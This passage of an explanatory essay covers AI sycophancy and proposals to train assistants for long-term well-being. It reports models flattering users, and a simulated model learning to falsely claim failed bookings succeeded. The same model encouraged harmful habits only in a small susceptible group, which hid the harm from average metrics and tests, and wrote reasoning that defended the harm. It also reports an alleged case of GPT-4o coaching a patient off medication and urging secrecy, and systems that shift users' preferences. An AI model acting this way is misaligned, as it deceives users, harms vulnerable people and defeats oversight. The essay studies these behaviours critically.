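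| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chats, the approving model made people about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

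People nevertheless preferred the approving replies and trusted them more. They often called the approving model "objective" or "honest", and Stanford University (2026) reports that people could not tell when a model was being too agreeable. One reason may be that models rarely say outright that the user is right. When a man asked if he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

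Warning people that they are talking to an AI may not help much. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, but its approval influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a neutral condition weakens the comparison. They left it out because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, they compared the flattering model with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. No one had established who was at fault in the participants' own disputes, so those who became surer of themselves may have been right. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and to how likely people said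 they were to come back. The researchers didn't check whether participants did come back, or whether they made up with the other person.

Meng's letter also questioned the human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. But the people in these experiments thought they were getting an outside opinion, and the approving model did not meet that standard.

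### Harm that an average conceals

The participants in these experiments were ordinary adults who had one conversation each. Some users are much easier to influence than others, and a model trained on user ratings may learn to treat those users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulations five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers took a small open model that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

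In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The users disliked hearing about the error, and the model began to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about personal problems, and some of them approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit. In the first version of this experiment, every user approved, and the model became harmful within a few rounds of training.

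They then made only 2% of the users susceptible. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, whom it could recognize from descriptions of their character, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Any detail that set these users apart would be enough, even if it didn't suggest they were gullible, because the model earned the most reward by giving each group what it approved of.

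A company that looked at average ratings would see nothing wrong. In a group of 1,000 users, 980 would get good advice, and the 20 who got harmful advice would give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI's A/B tests relied on such aggregate measures. Standard sycophancy tests didn't reveal the problem either, because the retrained model scored about the same as the original when only 2% of users were susceptible.

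Williams and colleagues had limited success in fixing the problem. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they barely reduced the harm in the conversations about personal problems, though they improved the model's test scores. Having another model screen out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip, which was harder to detect.

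The researchers also let one of the retrained models write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer can't rely on a model's own statements that it has the user's well-being in mind. The reasoning doesn't prove an intention, because such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

All the users were simulated, and the authors concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The simulations show that training on approval can produce this pattern, but not how often it does so in commercial products. They also show why personalization is no safeguard, since the model adapted closely to each user while pursuing the same fixed target.

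### The users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and users made the opposite complaint. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. It cites a report in The Verge about people mourning GPT-4o. These people missed the version that OpenAI had restored after withdrawing the April update, not the update itself, which had lasted only a few days.

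A widower who has talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year might find its replacement curt. He would know better than anyone at OpenAI what those evenings were like. A hedonist would count the comfort he got from them and the grief he feels now that the model is gone. On a simple desire theory, losing the model is bad for him because he wanted to keep it.

His grief is still weak evidence that the model was good for him. People who gave up Facebook for a month missed it but reported higher well-being. As evidence, his fondness for GPT-4o has the same flaw as OpenAI's A/B test, because the company had trained the model partly on what users liked. As with Parfit's drug, the product may have created the want that it satisfies. Only trials that compare people with and without such attachments can show their average effect, and even those can't determine what is best for this man.

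If he values GPT-4o because he thinks it gives him an honest opinion of his decisions, he is probably wrong and would want to know. Telling him appeals to his own standards. If he knows that it agrees with almost everything and enjoys its company anyway, OpenAI has no mistake to correct. Taking the model away for his own good would then be paternalism, and the company would need a stronger reason, such as evidence that he is losing touch with reality or putting himself in danger. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people may like sycophantic models less once they can see the sycophancy, but they did not test this.

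OpenAI can see patterns across millions of conversations that no user can see, but it is not a neutral judge of users' well-being because it profits when people come back. It also misread its own evidence in April 2025. Clinicians are better placed to recognize a delusion, but they have no special authority on whether a lonely man should spend his evenings with a chatbot. Other people also have a stake. If the model persuades him that he owes his daughter no apology, his own satisfaction can't settle whether that was good advice.

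The best approach is probably to let users decide on tone and companionship, while holding the model to standards of honesty that their ratings can't override. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that the two can be separated. In their first experiment, they rewrote the replies to sound either warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. Both depended on whether the reply approved of what they had done. If this holds in longer conversations, a developer could keep much of the warmth people missed and remove the unearned agreement.

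After the April update, OpenAI promised users a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Anderson and colleagues go further by proposing a mode trained for long-term well-being. Letting users choose a personality helps with tone, since the people who found ChatGPT gushing may not be the ones who found it cold, but it doesn't solve sycophancy because users can choose a personality that flatters them.

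### After GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal article of 10 October 2026. It also says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

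These are OpenAI's own figures. A rate per response can also be misleading for long conversations. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but the worst ones would be more dangerous.

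Independent researchers have also found improvement. According to Digital Trends, a team from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings make OpenAI's claim of progress more credible, but they don't confirm the two-thirds figure.

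The Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and noted that some of the cases involved models other than GPT-4o. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which PolitiFact calculated to be about 1.2 million people. Many of them may have been in distress before they turned to ChatGPT, and some would have died whatever it told them. These associations therefore can't show how many deaths the chatbot caused. Good average results can't rule out that it caused some, because the harm may fall on a small group.

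Courts have to assess causation one case at a time. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyer says ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything" their son said. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the chatbot wrote, since it could have given him crisis resources and also validated his despair in other messages.

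In a later case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI withdrew the model. The allegations remain unproven. IBTimes UK reports that the family's lawyers argue in part from the Model Spec, which lets users override its guidance on medical advice but not its rule against reproducing copyrighted text. They say medication advice should have had an equally firm limit. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had discontinued the model.

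By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Eight state attorneys general then announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. On 16 October, plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Several families have filed in San Francisco, where it is still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

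## A proposal to train assistants for long-term well-being

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised better tests but would still train its model partly on users' ratings. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider of a large language model should offer at least one mode that it trains and evaluates for users' long-term well-being, not for approval of the next answer. Users would have to switch this mode on. Ordinary preference training could remain the default, since it works well for coding or summarizing, where people can judge the result at once.

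The authors don't commit to a theory of well-being. They use the word to mean how much a conversation supports a person's life over the following days, weeks or longer, and they list outcomes that a developer could measure, including less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. A developer who trains a model on that list has decided what counts as good for the user before the model runs. The authors are therefore proposing a fixed objective, though one that leaves the user more room than a points formula would.

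### What the mode would change

Anderson and colleagues think that preference training already determines by default when to measure well-being, whose interests count, and how the assistant should behave.

Today, the measure is whether a user or rater approves of an answer at the end of a turn. The new mode would use delayed outcomes and evaluate a whole series of conversations. It would also add constraints on harm to others and on damage to a shared understanding of the facts, because the current score counts only the current user's satisfaction and leaves out effects on, for example, a sister or colleague who has to live with the advice. The developer would also check whether the model agrees with some groups of users and challenges others.

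Current assistants mostly comply unless a safety rule stops them, so they have few options between complying and refusing. Under the proposal, users could choose a role for the assistant. Suppose a man asks for help with a resignation letter. A concierge would write it. A collaborator would ask what he wants to do next and help him compare the options. A coach would remind him that he had planned to save six months' pay before leaving, and ask what has changed. The coach would have to explain its objection briefly, in terms of his goals or the evidence, and he could overrule it and get his letter.

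As well as being polite, the explanation may affect whether users take the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, describes an experiment in which researchers varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice, which suggests that users weigh an assistant's reasons.

### What two scores would reward

The paper's main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose a woman has been on several dates with a man who now takes days to answer her messages. Once a week for eight weeks, she asks an assistant whether he is losing interest. A comforting assistant tells her he is "probably just busy". A candid one says slow replies can mean many things, asks how he behaves when they meet, and suggests she talk to him.

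If raters give the comforting answer 0.9 and the candid answer 0.6, the comforting answer wins in each of the eight weeks. Anderson and colleagues point out that there is nothing wrong with a single comforting answer. Repeating it harms her because she puts off finding out where she stands, and no single comparison includes the effect of that delay.

A trajectory score would compare the two assistants over the whole eight weeks. Suppose that she rates how things turned out from 0 to 10. With the candid assistant she gives a 7 whatever the man's feelings are, because she learns about them early. With the comforting assistant she gives a 9 if he really was busy, and a 3 if he wasn't and she wishes she had seen it sooner. If *p* is the probability that he was busy, the expected score for comfort is:

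$$9p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 6p$$

Comfort beats candour only if *p* is above two-thirds. If 40% of such men are just busy, comfort scores 5.4 and candour scores 7.

The trajectory score therefore rewards reassurance where it is usually correct, and doesn't reward bluntness for its own sake. A developer would need many such cases to learn which kind of answer does better, because the comforting assistant will sometimes get a 9 by luck.

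### From a late result to a training signal

A single number that arrives after eight weeks gives a learning system little information, because it doesn't show which of perhaps a hundred messages helped. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training tends to drift towards frequent signals, such as ratings, even when a rarer one is closer to what the developer wants. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to build a better signal and rank them by cost.

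The easiest method is to score each answer for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. The score could reflect whether the answer helps the user live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, invites her to consider the other person's perspective, and comforts her without endorsing her interpretation. The candid answer above would do well on all three. But researchers would first have to check that these behaviours predict how people's lives go, and a model could learn to raise its score by adding "How might he see it?" to every reply.

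A more resource-intensive option is a value model, which reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will turn out. Developers can use its predictions to reward progress along the way, but doing this carelessly can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university lecture slides, describes an experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

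Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds a bonus whenever the learner moves to a new state *s′*:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential. Suppose the woman starts unsure, with a potential of 0. The potential is 3 after she says what worries her and 6 after she talks to the man. It returns to 0 at the end of the episode, and she rates the outcome 7.

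| Step | Outcome reward | Shaping bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says what worries her | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
| She talks to the man | 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| The episode ends and she rates it | 7 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The assistant now earns something at each step, but the total is still 7. If it soothes her back into uncertainty after the first step, it loses the 3 points it gained. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward and no deduction for steps back, helping her find out would earn 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 points, but the assistant could earn 15 by drawing out her worry and soothing it away five times.

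Ng and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, potential-based shaping never changes which behaviour is best, though it can affect how fast a system learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for a common family of algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial guesses, and warned that bad guesses can slow learning. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the best total reward still to come from each state. A value model estimates something close to that, so it could serve as the potential.

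Shaping does not determine which outcome to reward. If a company replaced the woman's rating with the number of minutes she spent in the app, the formula would spread that reward over her conversations in the same way. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone must first specify the long-term objective.

The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole trajectories and preferring those that end with less regret or more clarity. This mostly avoids having to work out how much each message contributed, but the developer has to find out weeks later how things went for each person. A value model also needs these results, because it learns to predict outcomes from recorded ones. The markers that are easy to collect have to be validated against the same results, so all three signals depend on a good measure of how a person's life is going.

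### Asking people how their lives are going

Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with questionnaires that psychologists already use. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and others published in 1985, has five statements, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), a copy of the form with scoring bands, labels a total of 20 as neutral and 31 or more as extremely satisfied.

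The scale suits a hedonist less well than someone who thinks people should judge their lives by their own standards, because it measures people's judgments of their lives rather than their moods. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* notes that the scale also has no time frame, which makes it an imprecise way to judge an assistant. If the woman's total rises from 22 to 25 during the eight weeks, the candid advice may be the cause, or a new job may be.

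The PERMA-Profiler is a broader measure, named after psychologist Martin Seligman's five pillars of well-being: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. In *The PERMA-Profiler*, Butler and Kern (2016) narrowed over 700 possible questions to three for each pillar and added eight on loneliness, physical health, negative emotion and overall well-being. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10 and receive a profile instead of one total, so someone can see that their work is going well but their friendships aren't. Butler and Kern tested the questions on tens of thousands of people, but write that no single model of well-being is best.

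A system that maximizes one number would have to disregard this caution and weigh meaning against accomplishment. Some items would also be risky as targets. One item, according to EdTech Books, measures how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy. Someone absorbed in a social media feed might score well on this, just as a painter absorbed in her work would. An assistant could also raise people's agreement with "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" by persuading them to want less.

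### A trial of personal advice

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used questionnaires of this kind to test whether advice from an ordinary chatbot helps people. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), they recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

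Eight of the groups discussed their chosen topic with versions of the model that combined three on-or-off settings: instructions based on psychological therapy that emphasized safety, instructions to give advice people could act on, and access to the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

Among people who had discussed a personal topic, 75.6% reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People did not become more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

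The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and related matters into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Roughly 6–8% of participants in every group had become clearly more depressed or anxious, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a subgroup in a way that the averages would miss.

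People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but that was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and a filter blocked the 0.09% of messages that might have been harmful. Because every group had conversations, the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

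Anderson and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that today's assistants aren't serving people well. It does show that an assistant can have a lot of influence on what people do without making them feel better. But no group used a model with a different objective, so the trial isn't evidence that one would do better, and their paper doesn't report testing one either.

The trial also shows how hard the training would be. At the follow-up, participants whose chatbot knew their personal details had slightly higher well-being (by 0.05) than those whose chatbot didn't, but they did no better than the hobby group. Detecting that difference took more than 2,000 people and several weeks, whereas preference training relies on many quick comparisons between answers. Broad well-being scales are therefore better suited to testing a finished model than to training one, and Anderson and colleagues recommend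 the scales mainly for studies. For training, they would look at narrower outcomes, such as whether someone regrets a particular decision.

### Scoring answers instead of lives

Most attempts to measure flourishing in AI score the text that models produce, because following people takes so long. Even experts can rate such text highly without knowing whether it helps. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a pair of studies by Anderson, Kumar, Tay and others, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. They judged it warmer and more effective, and were more willing to seek such advice again. One of the models was GPT-4o. In the UK trial, its advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies.

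*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than two-thirds of the questions have set answers, and many come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and world religions. Other language models acting as experts grade the free-text answers. The score for each dimension therefore depends partly on knowledge, and knowing anatomy doesn't ensure that a model is good for users' health.

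The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so a high score on one dimension can't fully make up for a low score on another. OpenAI's o3 ranked first of 28 models with 72, below the target of 90, which the authors call somewhat arbitrary. o3's lowest score was 43, for faith.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, come closer to real use by simulating six-turn conversations with teenagers and adults. They tested ten models on 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. For example, guiding a student towards a solution counts as good behaviour, while doing the work without any teaching counts as harmful. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed good behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. Some scenarios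 put pressure on the model, so these figures don't estimate how often harm occurs in everyday use.

A language model judged the conversations, and in 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with it. That is reasonable evidence that the judge correctly identifies the behaviour the criteria describe. Any evidence that the behaviour is good for people has to come from the studies behind each criterion, and what is good also depends on the person. For example, a student with a job and a midnight deadline might reasonably want the assistant to do the work.

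### Why write the objective down

That student can at least find the criterion and argue with it. The best reason to specify an objective is that people can audit it, compare systems against it, and contest it.

For auditing, Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimizes for, whether that is engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Providers would rerun the same well-being tests after every major update and publish the results, including whether the new version agrees with users more readily than the old one in the same situations. OpenAI had no such test when it launched the April 2025 update. If several companies used the same tests and published their results, users and regulators could compare the results across companies.

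The faith dimension in Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark shows how people can contest an objective. Most of the dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing but not a principal part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. A critic who disagrees with including it can remove it and recalculate, which raises o3's score from 72 to 78. A believer can object that the questions miss what matters about faith. People can't have this argument about a model trained on thumbs-ups, because there is no record of why users liked its answers.

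Writing a formula also makes trade-offs visible. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose adding flourishing to the quantities that companies already maximize:

$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

Π stands for profit, engagement or output, *F* for flourishing, and α and β for how much each counts. *F* is itself a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. If the six have equal weights, an assistant that raises emotional well-being by 12 points and lowers relational well-being by 6 raises *F* by 1, so the formula alone would count cheering people up while isolating them as progress. Ruan and colleagues therefore want to limit how much any one dimension or group may lose, and want the public to have a say in the weights. They stress that the framework is untested and isn't a ready-made reward function.

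Facebook's MSI formula was also explicit, down to the points for each comment, but outsiders learned the details only through a leak. Its precision did little good inside the company, because staff came to treat the score as the goal. An explicit objective helps users mainly if the company publishes it and someone independent checks how it affects people. Even then, publishing the objective reveals what the developer rewarded but not everything the model learned.

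### Paternalism, privacy and feasibility

Critics may object that training a model for people's own good is paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback, and can overrule it or switch the mode off. This answers the most serious form of the objection, since nobody has to accept a coach. The paper's comparisons are less reassuring. Although people choose to hire a mentor, another of the paper's examples of good care is a parent who refuses a child candy, and the child never agreed to that arrangement.

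The authors concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want these audited too. Some steering is hard to avoid because the developer has already decided that clarity and low regret are worth having. The woman in the example might prefer eight hopeful weeks to an early answer. If she says so, a coach that respects her goals should stop pressing her. The constraints that protect other people need a different defence. An assistant that declines to help her read the man's private messages is protecting him, so the charge of paternalism doesn't apply.

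Making the mode optional also limits how much good it can do. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred approving replies, so those who most need a coach may never choose one. Those who do can turn it off as soon as it objects. The mode could let people commit in advance, for instance to a day's delay before they can turn the coach off, but that would put their earlier wishes ahead of their present ones.

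On privacy, the proposal promises only opt-in follow-ups that collect as little as possible. It adds that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits the results. That is a good reason to examine current practice, but it doesn't make the new data harmless. To learn from the woman's rating, a developer has to connect it to what she and the assistant wrote about a man who did not agree to this. Under the proposal, the assistant should also notice patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep, so that it can slow down and name the problem. To do that, it has to keep track of intimate conversations over time.

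Voluntary follow-ups also bias the results. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are glad of the advice they got and 400 regret it. If half of the satisfied users and a fifth of the unhappy ones answer the survey, the company will get 300 positive responses and 80 negative ones. It will conclude that 79% of users were glad of the advice, when the true figure is 60%. To correct for this, it would need more data about who didn't answer and why.

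A cheaper alternative is to change the product without retraining the model, by giving it clearer roles and better instructions. Anderson and colleagues argue that such measures will keep conflicting with a model trained to please. The UK trial partly supports them, because its safety-oriented instructions had no measurable effect on well-being or on how often the model gave harmful advice. But giving the model access to personal details, the only setting that improved well-being at the follow-up, also required no retraining. Developers should probably try such changes first and compare them with a retrained model, since the comparison would also provide the evidence that the proposal lacks.

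Better surveys would not solve the problem that an assistant can change the standards users judge by. Suppose the comforting assistant gradually teaches the woman to expect little from the men she dates. After eight weeks she may report no regret because she now judges by standards the assistant helped to form, and her answers will count as a success in the trajectory score.

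## A formal model of users whose preferences change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's wishes an AI assistant should follow when those wishes change. In their example, Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food.

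The question is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely content, though she would have been horrified by this when she made her first request. A survey at the end would record a success, as it would for the woman in the dating example.

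### A fixed goal that the machine does not know

One response is Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, formalizes this proposal in a model now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does. The robot should help the person get what she wants without coming to want it for itself. For example, if it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee.

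Because the person and the robot share the reward, she gains by teaching it. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed she was working alone and initially considered all values of θ equally likely would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that recognizes this as a signal that θ is near 0.5 will make 50 of each, worth 50.

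Researchers are still extending these games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, while most earlier studies had around ten. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least about 63% of what the best joint plan would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

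In the original definition, the reward parameters are "static" and are drawn once, at the start of the game. An assistant built this way could treat Alice's request for fast food only as evidence about what she had wanted all along. The model cannot represent the possibility that she changed her mind, or that the assistant changed it.

### Letting the goal change

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

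$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

In Alice's case, the states $\mathcal{S}$ could describe what is in her kitchen, and the actions $\mathcal{A}$ could be suggesting a salad, soothing her or ordering a burger. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she would judge an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the assistant's action, so an action can change Alice's cognitive state as well as what is in her kitchen.

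Each reward function scores every step, including steps Alice would take if she had different preferences. While Alice cares about her health, she can judge the burgers she would eat if she stopped caring about it, and her judgment may be the opposite of the one she would make then.

An engineer might object that Alice's frame of mind could be part of the state, with one reward function covering everything. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either means scoring each moment by the frame of mind she is in at that moment, which is a debatable choice, or leaves open which frame of mind should be used for scoring.

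A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total score when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. The assistant can follow a policy that all of Alice's possible selves prefer unless the situation is ambiguous, in which case someone has to decide which selves' scores count.

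### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts in his natural state and uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is in his natural state at the next step. In each state, he scores the system's actions as follows.

| Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
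| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is optimal for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning typically add up the user's engagement over time. Each click comes from the user as he is at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues argue that these systems in effect maximize what they call real-time reward:

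$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The horizon *H* is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. If the system never influences Bob, its total reward is 10*H*. If it always influences him, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later step at +100, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Over two steps, the total is 0 with influence and 20 without it. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The gap keeps growing with *H*, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100.

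A hedonist could defend this result if the scores were right and measured pleasure, because Bob loses once and benefits at every step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the scores makes sense only if both Bobs use the same scale, which nobody has established. Over ten steps, natural Bob could prevent the influence by scoring the first step below −800. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

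Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which both of a person's selves would rather be left alone than influenced. The first self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The second, which exists only after influence, scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore earns more by doing what neither self wants, because the second self scores both options higher. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the person's unanimous judgment. A hedonist might say that someone who enjoys everything more is better off, whatever they think about how it happened. This disagreement resembles the one about Nozick's experience machine.

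### Serving the self who asked first

Developers could instead score every step by the preferences the user started with. If later preferences don't count, the system seems to have no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward. They say that a common approach to alignment, learning a user's reward function and then training a system to maximize it, may amount to optimizing initial reward.

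Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them, the system should draw him back in, regardless of what he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If a user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot could do the same by encouraging patterns the user would otherwise have come to question. Measuring preferences again later may not help, since a locked-in user may sincerely ask for more of the same.

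Another example uses *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. The player starts out caring only about the score and about delivering plates of soup, but doing a job makes her enjoy it more. After she puts one onion in a pot, she likes that job as much as delivering soup. A robot that maximizes her initial reward would stop her from ever handling an onion, even when an onion would raise the score, because she might come to enjoy it. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can earn more reward. The robot could therefore block the plates until she gives up on them and learns to like onions.

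The third example is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should get him to write and keep him writing, because the objective counts only the scores he would give with his original ambition. Once he was a poet, Derek would actually score each step at −10, for a total of −500 after 50 steps. Even if he scored each step at −1,000, the best policy would be the same. The objective also fails to preserve the preferences it serves, since Derek would lose his ambition by fulfilling it.

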